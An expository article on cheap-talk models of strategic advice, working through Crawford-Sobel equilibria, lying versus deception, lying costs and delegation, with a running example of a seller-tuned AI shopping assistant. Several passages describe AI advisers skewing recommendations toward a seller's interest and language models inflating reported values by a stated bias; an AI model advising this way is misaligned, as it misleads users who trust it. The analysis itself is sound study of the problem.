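# Preference bias and the informativeness of advice in cheap-talk models

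## The adviser, the decision-maker and messages that cost nothing

In economics, cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and that the listener cannot check. The theory studies an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker needs in order to choose well, when the two want somewhat different choices. For example, a surgeon who earns more from operating than from waiting advises a patient, or a division manager who wants a bigger budget reports to head office. The adviser can say anything, and the decision-maker, knowing this, has to work out how much to believe.

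The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). It found that an adviser whose preferences differ somewhat from the decision-maker's can still pass on useful information, but only in a coarse form, and that the adviser can convey more when their preferences are closer. Researchers have recently applied the model to AI advisers. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that companies deploy language models whose objectives differ from the user's. For example, a sales assistant earns from purchases and a recommender from engagement.

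### The order of play

The game has two players, an adviser and a decision-maker, called the sender and the receiver in most of the literature. Chance first determines a fact called the state, ω. In the standard example, ω is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser learns ω exactly and sends the decision-maker one message. The decision-maker then revises its beliefs about ω and picks an action *a*, also a number.

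The decision-maker wants the action *a* to equal ω and loses (*a* − ω)². The adviser wants it to equal ω + *b* and loses (*a* − ω − *b*)². The number *b* is the bias, the distance between the two ideal actions. If ω = 0.40 and *b* = 0.1, the decision-maker's ideal action is 0.40, the adviser's is 0.50, and each loses 0.0025 if the action is 0.45. "Wants" means only that a player's payoff is highest at that action, so the word applies to software as well as people.

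The talk is cheap only in the sense that the message appears in neither formula. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, attribute the idea that costless messages must be worthless to a verbal confusion. They point out that people act on costless messages, and a misinformed listener may do something that hurts the speaker too.

Their example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer initially thinks the two are equally likely. It has a demanding job, which suits high ability, and an undemanding one, which suits low ability. In the first version, Sally would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, and a mismatch gives both sides nothing. A good match gives Sally 2 and the employer 1 if her ability is high, and gives Sally 1 and the employer 3 if it is low. Sally tells the truth about her ability, and the employer believes her, because a lie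 would land her in a job she dislikes. The second version differs only in that a low-ability Sally also gets 2 from the demanding job, because it pays better and nobody monitors performance closely. She then claims high ability whether or not she has it. The employer learns nothing from the claim and gives her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one.

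Before 1982, economists understood cheap talk in games of pure conflict and pure coordination. Crawford (2010), in *Gray Eminence?*, a memoir of his career, recalls that most people then thought cheap talk could not credibly convey anything, partly because of Michael Spence's 1973 work on costly signals such as education. This is true in a game of pure conflict, because a message that helped the listener would hurt the speaker, who would rather send one without content. But Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) had made clear that talk works very well when the players only need to coordinate. Crawford and Sobel wanted to know what happens between these extremes. Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey were working on a similar question at about the same time. Later authors usually say that their paper, *A Two-Person Game of Information Transmission* (Green and Stokey 1980), circulated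 in 1981, though its record is dated March 1980. It lets the two players disagree about prior probabilities as well as outcomes, and was not published in a journal until 2007.

In the in-between case, Sally's ability lies on a continuous scale and more demanding jobs pay more. She wants the employer to think she is better than she is by the amount *b*, but not so much better that she ends up in a job she cannot handle.

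### Equilibrium, babbling and the posterior mean

The players' predicted behavior is an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that meets two conditions. Neither player could gain by changing only its own strategy, and the decision-maker's beliefs follow from the adviser's strategy by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. For example, when *b* = 0.1, it is not an equilibrium for the adviser to report ω exactly and the decision-maker to follow the report, because at ω = 0.40 the adviser could report 0.50 instead and cut its loss from 0.01 to zero.

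With squared losses, the decision-maker's best reply to any message is the posterior mean, the average of the states weighted by how likely each is given the message. A decision-maker who learns only that ω lies in the upper half of the scale should choose 0.75.

It follows that an adviser cannot systematically fool its listener in equilibrium. The listener knows the adviser's strategy, so its estimate may be imprecise but is right on average. Crawford writes that this disappointed him and Sobel, who had hoped to learn something about lying and deception. The equilibrium analysis therefore does not cover any harm that comes from people simply believing a biased adviser.

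Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the adviser's messages have no connection with the state, the decision-maker ignores them, and neither has a reason to behave differently. In the standard example, the decision-maker then chooses 0.5 every time. Babbling is an equilibrium even when the players want exactly the same thing, a result Farrell and Rabin call absurd if the two share a language. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In the mathematical model, words have no usual meaning, so Sally could just as well say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided that the employer knows the code.

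Under full revelation, the opposite of babbling, the decision-maker can work out the exact state from the message. The equilibria of most interest are those between these two extremes, where the adviser reveals only which interval, or cell, contains ω.

### How much a message tells

Informativeness has three common measures. Expected squared error is the decision-maker's average loss when it responds as well as it can. The number of cells is how many distinct intervals the messages separate. Mutual information measures how much messages reduce uncertainty about the state; a message that halves a set of equally likely possibilities carries one bit. Hasani Balyani and colleagues sort the states into 20 equal bins and divide the mutual information by its maximum, which gives a score from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The table gives all three measures for simple cases in the standard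 example.

| What the message reveals | Expected squared error | Cells | Mutual information as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether ω is above 0.5 | 0.021 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Whether ω is above 0.9 | 0.061 | 2 | 0.11 |
| The exact state | 0 | no limit | 1 |

The two middle rows have the same number of cells but very different errors, so one cannot estimate the error well from the number of cells without also knowing where the boundaries are.

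The adviser shares the decision-maker's interest in a low error. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that with squared losses, the adviser's expected loss in equilibrium equals the decision-maker's plus *b*². At *b* = 0.1, the adviser's expected loss is about 0.093 under babbling and only 0.01 under full revelation. Before it learns the state, the adviser would gladly commit to revealing everything. But it has no way to commit, and once it knows the state, it is tempted to skew its report.

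### False statements that inform, true ones that do not

In the model, whether a statement is literally true is separate from its informativeness, which is how much the listener learns from it. Everyday talk about honesty conflates the two. Suppose an adviser is known to add 0.1 to every figure, so that it reports 0.50 when the state is 0.40. A listener who knows this can subtract 0.1 and recover the exact state, even though every statement is false. An adviser who says "the figure is somewhere between 0 and 1" is telling the truth but gives the listener no information.

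*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying and deception separately. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes what the speaker believes to be the state. It is true if its accepted meaning includes the state, and the whole truth if it picks out the state alone. These definitions do not depend on the audience, but deception does, because it concerns the beliefs a message produces. Roughly, a message is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another that would have left the listener's beliefs closer to the truth. Inflated claims by sellers or in letters of recommendation are therefore lies, but they do not deceive an audience that expects and discounts them. An honest statement can still lead a listener to a wrong conclusion.

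Sobel shows that one can rewrite any equilibrium of the Crawford and Sobel game so that the adviser always tells the truth, by having it name only the interval that contains the state. One can also rewrite any equilibrium in which talk has some effect so that the adviser lies but every action stays the same. In pure cheap talk, counting false statements therefore does not show how much a decision-maker has learned. This matters for testing AI advisers, since some language models respond to a stated bias by announcing the true value plus that bias.

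Literal truth still matters, because the exaggeration of 0.1 is harmless only to a listener who knows about it. A newcomer who believes the figure of 0.50 does exactly what the adviser wanted and bears a loss of 0.01. Literal truth protects people who don't know what to expect from the speaker, including many users of a new product.

### Three grounds for honest advice

An adviser might be honest for three possible reasons, and a formula from Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, helps to tell them apart. The adviser's payoff has one part that depends on the action and the state, as before, and another that subtracts a cost for lying. This cost is *k* times a function that grows with the distance between the adviser's claim and the truth. When *k* is zero, the model reduces to cheap talk.

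**Incentive alignment** rewards honesty or penalizes lying without changing the adviser's preferences over decisions, so the bias *b* remains. Auditors do this when they fine people for false tax returns, as does an employer who pays an analyst for accuracy. Suppose for illustration that the listener believes every figure and that the penalty equals the squared size of the lie (*k* = 1). An adviser with *b* = 0.1 would then overstate by 0.05, half as much as without the penalty.

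**Preference alignment** removes the conflict. If *b* is zero, the adviser has no reason to mislead and nobody needs to watch it, as with Sally in the first version of her story.

Finally, the adviser may have **a preference for honesty itself**. It still wants a different decision, but it dislikes saying what is false. Some people appear to be like this. Farrell and Rabin cite bargaining experiments in which participants reached better deals than theory allows for purely self-interested players with private information. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. Kartik cites later experiments that support the same conclusion.

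In Kartik's formula, *k* can represent either a fine for lying or an aversion to it. A fine works only if somebody can find out the state afterwards, at least some of the time, and it stops deterring lies when the checks stop. An adviser's aversion to lying persists across settings, whether or not anyone checks. But it is hard for an outsider to confirm, because an adviser that merely expects an audit may behave the same way.

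An adviser who dislikes making false statements may still give uninformative advice because, as explained above, it can be vague. To rule that out, the adviser would have to care about whether the listener's beliefs are accurate as well as whether its own statements are true.

### A shopping assistant that a seller pays

Suppose a shop offers an AI assistant to help customers choose a laptop. The laptops lie on a scale from 0 (the cheapest) to 1 (the most expensive), and ω is the position of the one that suits the customer best. The assistant can judge ω from the conversation, but the customer doesn't know it. The seller has tuned the assistant for revenue, but customers return laptops that are far too expensive for their needs, so the assistant's payoff is highest at ω + 0.1. If the seller counted only sales of the top model and returns cost nothing, the customer could learn nothing from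 a recommendation, as in the second version of Sally's story.

Any of the three grounds might make this AI assistant's recommendations trustworthy. A regulator might fine the seller for false claims, which requires a way of checking them. The seller might train the assistant on customer satisfaction instead of revenue, which moves *b* towards zero, but it would need to be willing to give up some revenue. Or a developer might train the assistant never to assert a falsehood, whatever its other purposes, which requires a training method that instils honesty and keeps it in place under commercial pressure. These approaches could be combined.

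How well the basic model describes the laptop shop depends on its strict assumptions. It assumes that the customer knows the size of the bias, but real customers may not know that a commission exists. The customer also draws the correct statistical conclusion from every message, whereas many people take recommendations more or less at their word. The two meet only once, so the assistant has no reputation to lose, although a real assistant serves many customers, some of whom talk to each other. The assistant cannot prove its claim, and the customer cannot look up a review. Wolitzky adds that the adviser cannot commit in advance to a disclosure policy, nor the decision-maker to a rule for responding. Some departures from these assumptions, such as the availability of evidence, help the customer, but others, such as credulity, do not.

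## Why exact reports break down and what can still be said

If the listener believes every figure, the adviser reports ω + *b*, or the top of the scale if ω + *b* exceeds it. In the laptop shop, where *b* is 0.1, the assistant reports 0.50 when the right laptop is at 0.40.

A customer who works this out can subtract 0.1 and recover the true figure, but only while the assistant keeps adding 0.1. Once the customer starts subtracting, the assistant does better to report 0.60, because the customer then settles on 0.50. If the customer subtracts 0.2, the report goes up to 0.70. In general, if the customer subtracts *d*, the assistant's best report is ω + *d* + *b*. The customer is right to subtract *d* only if the assistant adds *d*, but the assistant does best by adding *d* + *b*, so both strategies can be best responses only if *b* = 0. Reports also cannot exceed 1, so if the customer subtracts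 0.2, the assistant reports 1 whenever the state is 0.7 or higher, and the customer can no longer tell 0.75 from 0.95.

A more elaborate code does not prevent exaggeration. Suppose each message is a fish's name that stands for exactly one state. When the state is 0.40, the assistant sends the name that stands for 0.50. The assistant can do the same with any code that reveals the exact state, so full revelation is never an equilibrium in the standard example when *b* is above zero.

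An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture from fall 2025 gives political examples. An adviser who generally favors intervention tells the president that this particular conflict is very serious, without mentioning that general preference. Someone who always wants lower interest rates says that inflation isn't really a problem.

### When there are only a few possible states

The argument so far assumes that the adviser can exaggerate by exactly as much as it wants. If the state can take only a few values, even the smallest possible lie may be too big to benefit the adviser.

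Suppose there are *K* possible states, equally spaced from 0 to 1, so that neighbors are 1/(*K* − 1) apart. The decision-maker believes every report. An honest report leaves the adviser at a distance *b* from its ideal action. If it claims the next state up, the action overshoots the truth by 1/(*K* − 1), and the distance from its ideal is 1/(*K* − 1) − *b*. (If *b* is larger than the whole gap, the lie obviously pays.) Honesty is at least as good as this lie when *b* ≤ 1/(*K* − 1) − *b*, or

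*b* ≤ 1/(2(*K* − 1)).

Exact truth is an equilibrium if the sender's bias is no more than half the gap between neighboring states. Exaggerating by one state then misses the sender's preferred action by at least as much as telling the truth does. Bigger exaggerations miss by more, and understatement moves the action the wrong way.

With two states, the adviser can have a bias as large as 0.5 and still tell the truth, but with eleven the limit is only 0.05. Kevin Smith derives the two-state case in slides for a Stanford course on disclosure and financial markets, and interprets the limit to mean that the adviser must not prefer the same one of the two actions in both states. The laptop shop assistant with a bias of 0.1 names the right model if the shop stocks five equally spaced models, but if it stocks eleven, a customer who believes the assistant ends up one model too high.

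An adviser who can't credibly report the exact state may still be able to give some information about it. Wolitzky considers the states 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 with a bias of 0.1875, which is more than half the gap between neighbouring states. If the adviser reports state 0 honestly, the resulting action is 0.1875 from its ideal. If it claims 0.25 instead, the action is only 0.0625 away, so it lies. Wolitzky then limits the adviser to saying whether the state is one of the lower two or one of the upper two. The critical state is 0.25, where the adviser's ideal action is 0.4375. If all four states are equally likely, the two messages lead to actions of 0.125 and 0.625, and the adviser lies because the second is closer to its ideal. But if 0.25 is much more likely than 0, and 0.75 much more likely than 0.5, the actions move up towards 0.25 and 0.75, and the adviser tells the truth.

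An uneven split can work even when the four states are equally likely. Suppose one message means "the state is 0" and the other means "the state is one of the other three", leading to actions of 0 and 0.5. At state 0, the adviser's ideal action is 0.1875, which is closer to 0. At state 0.25, it is 0.4375, which is closer to 0.5. The adviser therefore gains nothing by lying. The low message is more precise than the high one, as also happens when the state is continuous.

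When states are discrete, there are also equilibria in which a message groups states that are not adjacent. *A note on optimal cheap talk equilibria in a discrete state space* shows that these equilibria are never the best for the decision-maker if the adviser's bias is upward and both payoff functions are concave, as they are with squared losses.

### Why the adviser cannot simply round

An adviser with a bias of 0.05 can honestly report any of eleven equally spaced states, but if ω can be any number between 0 and 1, the same adviser cannot honestly report it even to the nearest tenth. At ω = 0.44 the honest report is 0.4, but the adviser wants an action of 0.49, so it says 0.5. On a continuous scale, some states always lie just below the point where the report changes, and in those states a small lie is enough to get the higher action.

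At each boundary, the adviser must therefore be indifferent between the actions that the messages on either side lead to. The simplest case has one boundary *t* and two messages, "low" and "high". After "low", the decision-maker knows only that ω lies between 0 and *t*, and chooses the midpoint, *t*/2. After "high", it chooses (1 + *t*)/2. If the adviser preferred the higher action when the state was exactly *t*, it would also claim "high" in states slightly below *t*, and if it preferred the lower action, it would claim "low" in states slightly above.

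With squared losses, indifference means that the adviser's ideal, *t* + *b*, is halfway between the two actions:

*t* + *b* = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*.

For the laptop assistant with *b* = 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3 and the two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. When the state is 0.3, the assistant wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. It prefers 0.15 in any lower state and 0.65 in any higher state, so it truthfully reports whether the state is above or below 0.3. The customer would learn more from a boundary at 0.5, but could not trust the answer, because the assistant would say "high" whenever the state was above 0.4.

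The boundary has to be above 0, so this works only if *b* is below 1/4. At 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium.

The extreme case beyond that limit is an adviser who always wants the highest action possible. If two messages led to different actions, the adviser would always send the one with the higher action, so all messages must lead to the same action. Smith points out that such an adviser can still reveal information, as long as it doesn't change the decision-maker's action. For example, the adviser can say "tea" when ω is in the bottom or top quarter of the scale and "coffee" when it is in the middle half. The message carries one bit of information, but the average state is 0.5 either way, so the decision-maker always chooses 0.5.

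### How many intervals are possible

The same reasoning works for any number of cells. Write the boundaries as *t*₀ = 0, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*ₙ = 1. The decision-maker's action in each cell is the cell's midpoint, and at every inner boundary the adviser's ideal must be halfway between the actions on either side:

*t*ⱼ + *b* = ½ [(*t*ⱼ₋₁ + *t*ⱼ)/2 + (*t*ⱼ + *t*ⱼ₊₁)/2].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

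(*t*ⱼ₊₁ − *t*ⱼ) = (*t*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ₋₁) + 4*b*.

Each cell is 4*b* longer than the one below it. The MIT lecturer explains why by starting with two neighboring cells of equal length. Their midpoints average to the boundary between them, so when the true value is at that boundary, the adviser, who wants something a bit higher, would choose the upper cell. The average has to rise by *b* to make the adviser indifferent. With the lower cell fixed, the upper midpoint has to rise by 2*b*. A cell's midpoint moves half as far as its upper end, so the upper end has to rise by 4*b*.

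The lengths of all *N* cells must add up to 1. If the first has length ℓ, the total is *N*ℓ + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), so

ℓ = [1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1)]/*N*.

The first cell must have a positive length, so an equilibrium with *N* cells exists only if

2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

The largest possible *N* is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up to a whole number.

In 2017 slides for a Columbia game theory course, Mark Dean solves directly for the boundaries in a version of the model where the listener has the bias. Translated to an adviser with an upward bias, his solution puts boundary *i* at *i*/*N* − 2*bi*(*N* − *i*). The boundary would be at *i*/*N* if all cells were equally long, and the bias pushes it down by 2*bi*(*N* − *i*).

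This condition is much stricter than the one for separate states. The table compares them for the same number of distinct reports.

| Number of distinct reports | Largest bias for exact truth, with that many equally spaced states | Bias must be below this, for that many cells on a continuous scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |

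With a bias of 0.05, an adviser can report exactly which of eleven separate states is true, but on a continuous scale can only report which of three intervals contains the value. The tolerable bias shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of reports for separate states, and to the square of that number on a continuous scale. Few intervals fit on the continuous scale because each extra one must be longer than all those below it. An adviser with the same preferences can therefore be fully reliable about a short list of options but quite vague about a quantity.

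### A bias of 0.04

Hasani Balyani and colleagues list the exact cells for several values of *b*, including 0.04. The number of cells, *N*, must keep 2*bN*(*N* − 1) below 1. This expression is 0.96 for four cells and 1.6 for five, so four is the maximum. The first cell has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each of the others is 0.16 longer than the one before.

| States in the cell | Length | Decision-maker's action | Share of the decision-maker's expected loss |
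|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | under 0.1% |
| 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 | 3% |
| 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 | 23% |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 | 74% |

The adviser has no reason to lie. When the true value is at the boundary 0.18, the adviser wants 0.22, which is 0.125 from both 0.095 and 0.345, the midpoints of the cells on either side. At the boundary 0.51 it wants 0.55, which is 0.205 from both 0.345 and 0.755. Just below that boundary, at 0.50, it wants 0.54. Telling the truth leaves the outcome 0.195 away from what it wants, and claiming the top cell would leave it 0.215 away, so the adviser tells the truth.

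The average squared error within a cell of length ℓ is ℓ²/12. The state falls in that cell with probability ℓ, so the cell contributes ℓ³/12 to the decision-maker's expected loss. The four contributions add up to 0.0132, compared with 0.0833 under babbling, so the advice removes about 84% of the loss.

That advice is useful, but the remaining errors are large relative to the disagreement. In any given state, the two players disagree by only 0.04 about what to do, while a typical error is about 0.115 (the square root of the mean squared error, 0.0132), almost three times as large. Most of the error comes from the coarse reports needed to keep the adviser honest.

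### Why reports are vaguest in the direction of the bias

The decision-maker learns the state to within 0.01 if it is in the lowest cell, but learns only that it is in roughly the upper half if it is in the highest. This difference comes from the adviser's upward bias. The adviser never wants to claim that a high state is low, so the decision-maker can believe a low report even when it is precise. The adviser often wants to claim that a low state is high, and is deterred only if the high report would lead to an action that is too high even for the adviser.

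A long upper cell has this effect because its midpoint is far from its lower end. Suppose the state is 0.60 in the example. The adviser wants 0.64 but gets 0.755. It gets a higher action than it wants in every state from 0.51 up to 0.715. It would like to say "high, but not that high", but if the decision-maker believed this message, the adviser would also send it in states below 0.51, and the message would no longer show that the state is above 0.51. An adviser that sees a state of 0.95 wants 0.99 but also gets 0.755. It can't prove how high the state is, because advisers who see lower states would also send any message that led to a higher action.

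If the adviser wanted actions lower than the decision-maker's, everything would be reversed, and the low reports would be the vague ones.

Smith applies this to how companies talk to investors. Managers who want a higher share price give more precise information when the company is doing badly. He suggests treating a manager's statement that a project is going well, without details, as the message for a wide upper cell. Analysts' buy, hold and sell recommendations may also correspond to cells of this kind. These are interpretations of familiar behavior, not tests of the model, and a manager could be vague for other reasons, such as fear of a lawsuit.

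### The adviser loses too

The adviser gains nothing from the lost information. In the example, its expected loss is 0.0148. If it could make the decision-maker believe exact and honest reports, its loss would be *b*², or 0.0016. Because it can't, it loses another 0.0132, about eight times the loss from the disagreement itself.

This happens because the adviser cannot shift the decision-maker's actions on average. In each cell the action equals the average state, so the errors, *e* = *a* − ω, average out to zero. The adviser's loss is the average of (*e* − *b*)², which equals the average of *e*² minus 2*b* times the average of *e*, plus *b*². The middle term is zero, so the adviser's loss is the decision-maker's loss plus *b*², or 0.0132 + 0.0016. The four actions, weighted by the lengths of their cells, average exactly 0.5, as they would if the adviser had no bias.

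### Which equilibrium to expect

With *b* = 0.04, there are also equilibria with three cells, two cells and one cell, which give the decision-maker expected losses of 0.0135, 0.0224 and 0.0833. The fourth cell, which covers only 1% of the states, therefore hardly reduces the loss in this case. As in the earlier comparison of boundaries at 0.5 and 0.9, the number of cells is a poor guide to the size of the error.

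Both players prefer the equilibrium with the most cells, which is a reason to expect it, but the definition of equilibrium does not select it. Wolitzky writes that Crawford and Sobel argued for it only informally. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (2008), by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, later gave the argument a firmer basis. An equilibrium passes their test if an adviser who sees the lowest state would not want to reveal it even if they could. The intuition is that a listener who expects advisers to exaggerate upwards should believe one who admits to seeing the lowest state.

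With *b* = 0.04, an adviser who sees a state of 0 wants an action of 0.04. If it revealed the state, the action would be 0, and it would miss its ideal by 0.04. In the four-cell equilibrium the action is 0.005, a miss of 0.035, so the adviser prefers not to reveal the state. In the three-cell equilibrium the action is about 0.087, a miss of 0.047, so it would rather reveal the state. The same is true by wider margins in the two-cell and one-cell equilibria, so only the four-cell equilibrium survives.

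Chen, Kartik and Sobel also show that their test follows from either of two small departures from pure cheap talk. In one, there is a slight chance that the adviser always tells the truth and that the listener always believes what it hears. In the other, lying very slightly lowers the adviser's payoff. Both results also require that the adviser sends higher messages in higher states and that the listener responds to higher messages with higher actions. Wolitzky notes that it is unclear how much one could prove without that requirement.

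### The general theorem

The rule that each cell is 4*b* longer than the last holds only for squared losses and a state that is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. Crawford and Sobel proved the result about intervals for a much wider class of cases. They assume that:

- the state is a single number in an interval, and both players know how likely its different values are
- each player's payoff changes smoothly and has one best action in every state, with actions getting worse the further they are from it
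- higher states make higher actions more attractive to both players
- the adviser's ideal action is always above the decision-maker's, by at least some minimum amount ε (the case of a downward bias is a mirror image).

Under these assumptions, every equilibrium divides the scale into a finite number of intervals, and the adviser in effect reveals only which interval the state is in. The number of intervals has a maximum, and an equilibrium exists for every whole number from one up to that maximum. At each boundary, the adviser is indifferent between the actions on either side. According to Wolitzky, the original proof contained an error in the step showing that fewer intervals are always possible if more are, and Kandori and Kono corrected it in 2019.

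The number of intervals must be finite, even though the adviser's vocabulary is unrestricted. Sobel's 2007 lecture notes and Wolitzky's both give the argument. If two different actions occur in the same equilibrium, the adviser chooses the lower one in some states and the higher one in others, so by continuity it is indifferent between them in some state *t*. Its ideal action at *t* must lie between the two. Below *t* it strictly prefers the lower action, and above *t* the higher one.

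When the decision-maker takes the lower action, it knows that the state is at most *t*, so this action can't be above its own ideal at *t*. Likewise, the higher action can't be below that ideal, because the decision-maker takes it knowing that the state is at least *t*. Both players' ideals at *t* therefore lie between the two actions. The ideals are at least ε apart, so the actions are too. Only finitely many actions that far apart fit on a scale of finite length.

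This argument gives a loose upper limit on the number of different actions. In the standard example, ε equals *b*, so a bias of 0.04 would allow about 25. The indifference conditions reduce this to the true maximum of four.

The proof refers only to which actions occur, so it covers every possible language. The adviser can use many phrases for the same interval, choose between them at random, or write a long report, but the decision-maker still learns nothing relevant to its choice beyond the interval. Wolitzky shows more generally that replacing each message in a cheap-talk equilibrium with a recommended action leaves the outcome unchanged. More detailed messages therefore don't make finer advice credible.

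The general theorem needs a further condition to establish that there is exactly one equilibrium for each possible number of intervals, and that both players prefer more intervals before they know the state. The condition applies to any two sequences of boundaries that start at the same point and satisfy the indifference conditions. The sequence with the longer first interval must also have higher boundaries at every later step. When this holds, both results follow, and the maximum number of intervals falls or stays the same as the bias grows. The standard example meets the condition.

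### Yes-or-no decisions

The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker can choose any action on a continuous scale. Smith considers a case where the decision-maker can choose only 0 or 1, as when deciding whether to buy an extended warranty. The state ω is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the decision-maker should buy if its expected value of ω is above 0.5. An adviser with bias *b* prefers a purchase whenever ω + *b* is above 0.5.

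With *b* = 0.1, the adviser says "buy" in every state above 0.4. The average state is 0.7 after "buy", so the customer buys, and 0.2 after "don't buy", so the customer doesn't. This is an equilibrium. The customer buys 60% of the time instead of 50%, and the purchases in states between 0.4 and 0.5 are mistakes from the customer's point of view. The customer knows some recommendations are bad but can't tell which, and following them is still better than ignoring them.

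Informative advice is possible up to a bias of 0.5, compared with 0.25 in the continuous case, because the customer can respond to "buy" in only one way and the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating further. The adviser also pushes the decision its way on average, which it could not do when the customer could adjust the action by degrees.

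## How much information is lost as preferences diverge

The lengths of the cells determine how much the adviser's bias costs the decision-maker. Adding up the cells' contributions of ℓ³/12 in an equilibrium with *N* cells in the standard example gives an expected squared error of

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the decision-maker would lose if all *N* cells were equally long. The second is the extra loss from the upper cells being longer than the lower ones.

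An extra cell lowers the first term of the loss and raises the second. Moving from *N* to *N* + 1 cells reduces the total loss if 2*bN*(*N* + 1) < 1, which is also the condition for an equilibrium with *N* + 1 cells to exist. The decision-maker therefore does best with the largest possible number of cells. As the bias grows, this maximum falls in steps of one, but the loss changes continuously because the lowest cell shrinks to zero width before it disappears.

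| Bias | Most cells possible | Decision-maker's loss | Share of the babbling loss that advice removes | *b*/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 96% | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 84% | 0.0133 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 68% | 0.0267 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 58% | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0% | 0.0833 |

### When the bias is small

The last column is an approximation for small biases, where the largest possible *N* is roughly 1/√(2*b*) by the earlier formula. With *N*² = 1/(2*b*), the first term of the loss is *b*/6 and the second is *b*/6 − *b*²/3, so the total is close to *b*/3.

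Advice becomes exact as the bias goes to zero. The loss is a squared error, so the typical error shrinks only with the square root of the bias, and halving the error requires a bias one quarter as large. At a bias of 0.01 the typical error is 0.057, almost six times the bias, and at 0.0001 it is about 58 times the bias.

Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, extends the approximation to states that are not equally likely and to biases that vary with the state. He writes the bias as an overall size β times a shape *b*(ω). His measure of coarseness, *c*, is the squared length of the cell around a state, divided by β. If *f* is the probability density of the state, then for small β

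*c*′ = 8 [*b*(ω) − *f*′*c*/(12*f*)],

where a prime means the rate of change as the state rises. The expected loss is β/12 times the average of *c*.

In the standard example, *f* is constant, so *c* = 8ω and the cell around ω is about √(8*b*ω) long. At a bias of 0.04, this formula gives lengths of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49 at the midpoints of the upper three cells. These match the exact lengths to two decimal places. The formula is wrong only for the lowest cell, which is tiny.

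The term with *f*′ comes from how the decision-maker responds to advice. If higher states are more likely, the average state in each cell is above the midpoint, so the decision-maker already chooses an action above the midpoint and the adviser has less reason to exaggerate. For example, the loss is about 0.27*b* if the density rises linearly from zero and about 0.33*b* if it falls linearly to zero, although babbling would produce the same loss in both cases.

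These results require payoffs that change smoothly around the ideal action. *Skewed Information Transmission* (Dilmé, 2018) considers two players who want the same action in every state but differ in how much they mind overshooting or undershooting it. For example, two managers might both want output to match demand, but one minds shortages more than surpluses. Suppose the decision-maker loses equally from errors in either direction, while the adviser loses half as much from an action that is too high as from one that is too low. Each cell is then twice as long as the one below it, and the top cell covers at least half the scale however many cells there are.

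If the adviser observes the state perfectly, these players also have an equilibrium with full revelation. But even slight noise in the adviser's observation, or a slight bias, eliminates it and leaves only the coarse equilibria. Advice can therefore be imprecise even when the players' ideal actions are nearly identical.

### Letting the adviser decide

The decision-maker could let the adviser choose the action instead of asking for advice. The adviser would pick ω + *b*, so every decision would be off by *b* and the loss would be *b*². At a bias of 0.04, the loss is 0.0016, compared with 0.0132 under the best possible advice. In the laptop shop, where the bias is 0.1, a customer loses 0.01 by letting the assistant choose, compared with 0.031 by listening and then choosing. The adviser also prefers to make the choice, because it then gets its ideal action every time.

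In the standard example, delegation is better than talk whenever talk can convey any information. With two or more cells, the term *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3 in the loss formula is at least *b*², the loss under delegation, and the formula's other term adds to it. Delegation also beats babbling for somewhat larger biases, up to about 0.289, where *b*² reaches 1/12, the loss under babbling.

Dessein (2002) showed more generally, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, that a principal prefers delegation to communication as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Dilmé extends the small-bias case to a broad set of payoff functions. When the bias is small, the loss from coarse advice is proportional to the bias, while the loss from delegation is proportional only to its square.

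Dessein also found cases where it is best to delegate to an intermediary. Suppose the adviser's bias is 0.25, so that talking to the decision-maker is useless and the decision-maker loses 0.0625 under full delegation. An intermediary with a bias of 0.125 is close enough to the adviser to learn which of two cells contains the state. The intermediary then chooses an action 0.125 above its best estimate. The decision-maker loses 0.036 from the coarse report and 0.016 from the intermediary's bias, or 0.052 in total. Keeping a veto over the adviser's choice usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

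The case for delegation depends on several assumptions, and one is that the decision-maker cannot take the decision back. A customer who sees the assistant choose the laptop at 0.50 knows that the right one is at 0.40 and would like to swap. If the assistant expects the customer to swap, its choice is just another message, and it again has a reason to exaggerate.

The decision-maker must also know that the bias is small. If an assistant always picks the most expensive laptop, the customer's average loss is 1/3. Suppose the customer might meet either this assistant or one with a bias of 0.1. If the chance of meeting the first is above about 23%, the customer does better by ignoring the advice and buying the middle model. When the bias varies from state to state, the expected loss from delegation is the average of the squared bias, so a few states with a large bias can add more to the loss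 than many states with a small one.

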